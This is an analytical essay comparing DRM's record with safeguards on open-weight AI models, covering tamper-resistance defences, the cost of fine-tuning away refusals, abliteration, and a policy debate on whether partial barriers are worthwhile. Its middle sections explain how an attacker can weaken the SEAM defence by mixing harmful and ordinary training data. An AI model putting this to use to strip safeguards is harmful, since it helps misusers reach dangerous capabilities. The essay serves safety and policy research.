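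The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but it warns about highly motivated attackers. Skill is becoming a weaker barrier, though most people will still have no reason to remove safeguards. Developers can also use the same AI agents as attackers to test their own models thousands of times before release, which should find many of the easy attacks. But attackers still move last, and they can use whatever agents exist a year after release.

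## Where do the precedents make model protection look harder than it is?

Film studios had to show their films to everyone who paid, they couldn't change them, and one good copy could replace the product everywhere. DRM's poor record partly reflects these handicaps, which a model's developer doesn't share, so it can make protecting a model look harder than it is. How misleading the record is depends on which ability the developer wants to withhold and who is trying to get it.

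### Customers have to see the film

People could have copied Blu-ray films even if nobody had ever stolen an AACS key. A player has to turn the disc into pictures and sound, and anyone can point a camera at the screen. This gap is called the analog hole. In *The Price of Music and the Analog Hole*, Ohm (2007) describes it as inevitable, because people can't see or hear a digital file until a machine converts it into something easier to copy. He and two co-authors copied songs by running a cable from one computer's sound output to another's input, and by placing a good microphone next to a good speaker. Both methods took time, and the microphone method needed expensive equipment, but neither took much technical knowledge.

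Film studios tried to stop people from recording video as it played. Macrovision added pulses to the video signal that disrupted recorders and made copies unwatchable. Blu-ray discs can carry a setting that makes players send a less detailed picture over analog cables. Neither measure stops someone from filming the screen, and in 2009 the studios' trade association advised teachers to film a monitor rather than copy a DVD.

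A developer can leave dangerous virology out of a model without affecting people who use it to translate letters or write software, whereas a studio has to put the film on the disc because the film is what people bought. If the knowledge was never in the weights, nobody can extract it by recording the model's answers, although someone who has the weights can still teach it to the model from other texts.

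This advantage is largest where the dangerous subject has clear boundaries. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering out a whole field of science can create a fairly durable safeguard, but filtering out a niche topic doesn't. They leave open whether it would work for hacking, because a company searching its own software for flaws needs much the same skills as a thief looking for a way in. In cybersecurity, then, the developer is in almost the same position as the studio, since its customers need what it would like to withhold.

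### Changing the product

A studio also has to protect the film without altering it, on players cheap enough to sell. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues considered players that check films for hidden marks and refuse to play unlicensed copies. Such a player is less useful than a rival without the check, so they doubted that manufacturers would build it unless the law required it. They also thought attackers would defeat the hardware within days, while customers would expect to keep it for years.

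A developer can add the protection once, before release. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, added the SEAM defence to a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 steps of training. The defence is entirely in the weights, so the user doesn't need special hardware.

But a developer who is free to change a model can also ruin it, and a ruined model is no more worth releasing than a film that copy protection has made unwatchable. When Hossain and colleagues built two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, into Llama models, the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%. Malicious attacks still raised the models' average harmfulness to at least 0.70 out of 1.

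### Worse copies and broken models

A stolen Title Key gives the thief a perfect copy. The analog hole gives a worse one, but the loss of quality doesn't matter much to most people. Ohm's *The Analog Hole is Worth Twenty-Four Cents* (2007) describes an online survey in which 70 people compared original songs with the cable and microphone copies. They could hear the difference, but would have paid 75 cents for a copy if the original cost 99. The prices were hypothetical, but the result suggests that a studio gains little from forcing pirates to settle for a slightly worse copy of a film.

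A developer could gain more from damage, because an attacker wants a model that is both harmful and competent. SEAM tries to make those two goals conflict. Let g_a be the slope of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the slope of the loss on ordinary ones. A training step of size η on harmful examples moves the weights by −η·g_a, which changes the ordinary loss by about

−η · (g_a · g_b)

If the slopes point in roughly opposite directions, g_a · g_b is negative, and a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the ordinary loss. For example, if both slopes have length 1 and their product is −0.9, a step of size 0.01 lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 and raises the ordinary loss by 0.009. The model then loses ordinary ability almost as fast as it gains harmful ability. SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, so the attacker has to take more of these steps. Wang and colleagues report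 that mild attacks left their models mostly harmless and that strong ones wrecked them.

An attacker can weaken this trap by training on harmful and ordinary examples together. The step is then −η·(g_a + g_b), and each loss changes by −η·(1 − 0.9), a fall of 0.001. Both abilities improve, but a tenth as fast as they would if the slopes were unrelated. This calculation holds only for small steps near the published weights, but it suggests that this kind of defence only delays an attacker unless the slopes are exactly opposed. Attackers can also avoid the trap by using abliteration, as Kuo and colleagues did.

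It's also unclear how much damage an attacker would accept. Hossain and colleagues note that an attack may succeed even if it exceeds the one-tenth loss allowed in their main tests. When they raised the limit to a fifth, they found more harmful versions of the models, especially two of the smaller Qwen3 models. But damage tends to spread to other abilities. When the knowledge score fell by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases.

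Someone who tampers with a model can keep an undamaged copy for other uses, so self-destruction helps only if it also ruins the model's answers on the forbidden subject. If it does, it could be a much better deterrent than a blurry picture, because a novice who asks a broken model about a pathogen may not notice that the answer is wrong, while a viewer can see that a film is blurry.

### The work each attacker has to do

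Anyone who downloads DeCSS can open a DVD without understanding how the program works. Biddle and colleagues call this "break once, break everywhere". By contrast, someone who wants to tamper with a model has to find data, pay for computing and test the result.

The computing needed to undo a model's safeguards is often cheap. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Casper and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether anyone can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

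Testing the result may be the harder part for an attacker. A pirate can see at once whether a film plays, but someone who has tried to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology needs to know whether its answers are right. The people with enough expertise to judge that probably need the model least.

Tamper resistance protects the public only until someone publishes the altered model. Biddle and colleagues considered the same problem for films. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people pass copies to one another, including swapped discs and file-sharing networks. They argued that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if the darknet could instantly deliver every file to everyone who wanted it. But even DRM that a single break defeats everywhere would work well if the darknet consisted of small groups that never exchanged files with each other.

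Models with their refusals removed spread almost as freely as in the worst case, because people share thousands of them on a public website. A model with restored weapons knowledge would probably spread more slowly. Biddle and colleagues expected small, overlapping groups of friends to be extremely efficient at sharing popular titles, because a few people nearby would already have a copy. Few people want a weapons adviser, so a nearby copy is much less likely. A website that hosted one could also face legal action, as the first music servers and Napster did, although copies would survive elsewhere.

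### What a 95% barrier is worth

Studios could tolerate a lot of piracy. Biddle and colleagues wrote that DVDs had succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations, even though attackers had broken their protection. Studios and record companies could also win people back with low prices and convenience. Ohm's team surveyed 90 people who got most of their digital music through illegal file sharing, and 80% said they would pay 20 to 40 cents for a legal download. An AI developer can't offer a would-be poisoner a legal alternative. It has far fewer people to worry about, but a single one of them could do enormous damage.

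Suppose a protection stops 95% of the people who try to break it. If 100 people try to copy a new film, the chance that they all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Somebody will almost certainly succeed and upload the film, and then the people who failed can download it.

Now suppose 20 people want to use a model to cause a disaster, and a safeguard has the same 95% chance of stopping each of them. Getting a working model is only one step, so assume that each person who has one has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If anyone publishes an altered model, all 20 get it. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

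| Who tries, and what they share | Chance that at least one of the 20 gets a working model | Average number who get one | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100% | 20 | 18% |
| Only the 20 try, and nobody shares | 64% | 1 | 1% |
| Only the 20 try, and one success in ten is published | 64% | 2.7 | 3% |
| Only the 20 try, and every success is published | 64% | 12.8 | 12% |
| 500 hobbyists also try, and one success in ten is published | 97% | 18.6 | 17% |

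If attackers don't share their results, the safeguard cuts the average number of people with a working model from 20 to one. Most people with a working model would fail at a later step, so the chance of a disaster falls from 18% to 1%. A critic can still fairly say that the safeguard usually fails, because at least one person gets past it 64% of the time.

The hobbyists undo nearly all of this benefit without meaning any harm. They might want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them, but misusers can download the same modified model. A developer might therefore protect a model better by training it to refuse fewer harmless requests, so that fewer people have a reason to attack it. The PlayStation 3 hackers made a similar argument when they blamed the serious attacks on Sony's decision to withdraw Linux support.

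In one way, the example overstates the benefit of safeguards, because it gives all 20 people the same chance of success. The person who gets through is likely to be the most skilled or best funded, and therefore the most dangerous. Suppose one of the 20 always gets through and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while the safeguard always stops the other 19, who have a 1% chance each. The chance of a disaster is about 26% without the safeguard and 10% with it, so stopping 95% of the people removes only about 60% of the risk.

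### The argument over partial barriers

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes a formal case that removable safeguards can be worth having. His model divides attackers into sophisticated ones, who can always remove a safeguard, and opportunistic ones, who often won't bother. The safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users, including people trying to defend against attacks. The net benefit of adding safeguards to an open release is

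(δ·m − β·f·d + b_G − b_O) / ρ + I_O − I_G

Here m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse and δ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. The defenders' ability is d, each unit of it prevents β of harm, and f is the fraction of that ability lost to the safeguards' inconvenience. The other yearly benefits of the release are b_G with safeguards and b_O without. Dividing by the discount rate ρ turns yearly amounts into a long-run total. I_G and I_O are the one-off losses, with and without safeguards, from releasing a model nobody can recall.

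Commey's illustrative values are δ = 0.62, m = 0.62, f = 0.13, d = 1.5, b_G = 0.34, b_O = 0.40, ρ = 0.35, I_O = 0.52 and I_G = 0.38. If β is 1, the safeguards prevent 0.38 of harm a year and reduce defence and other benefits by 0.26. The total is about 0.51 in their favour. They stop being worthwhile if they deter less than about a third of opportunistic misuse.

Publication matters to that threshold because Commey's model treats δ as fixed. Once a stripped version is easy to find, opportunistic users no longer have to do anything difficult, and δ could fall well below a third. Commey says that removable safeguards can go either way. He also ran a more detailed version of the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. In the rest, it was better to keep the AI model under the developer's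 control or to give selected defenders early access. These shares changed a lot when he widened or narrowed the assumptions, and he warns against reading them as probabilities.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a more modest case for partial barriers, arguing that guardrails aren't enough by themselves but still add something to a wider set of protections. This is reasonable if the other protections exist. For biological weapons, they could include controls on laboratory materials, which work whether or not the model refuses.

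On the other side, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that neither safeguards nor current regulations can contain the risks of advanced open-weight models. It says developers should release such models openly only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce the risks effectively. It adds that the lack of any catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that a company that has barely tested its model can release one that another company would consider too dangerous to publish. But it still calls for more investment in safeguards.

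Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests for tampering, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations. A weak safeguard could then make things worse by persuading a company to publish a model it would otherwise have withheld. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature, though it finds that data filtering looks more robust.

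Neither side expects safeguards to stop a skilled attacker. Commey's argument is strongest when a developer has decided to publish and is considering safeguards, because even a small deterrent may be worth a little inconvenience. Özcan and colleagues are more convincing on whether to publish at all, especially if one success could kill thousands of people. A 95% barrier might cut the risk from such a model by a factor of 18 or hardly at all, and the developer has to choose before knowing who will try to break it or whether they will share the result.

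This choice is harder because it depends on what the safeguard covers. Many people want to remove refusals, so altered copies are easy to find and the barrier does little to stop even casual misusers. A barrier around weapons knowledge may last longer because few people want to break it, but a single failure there would also do the most harm.
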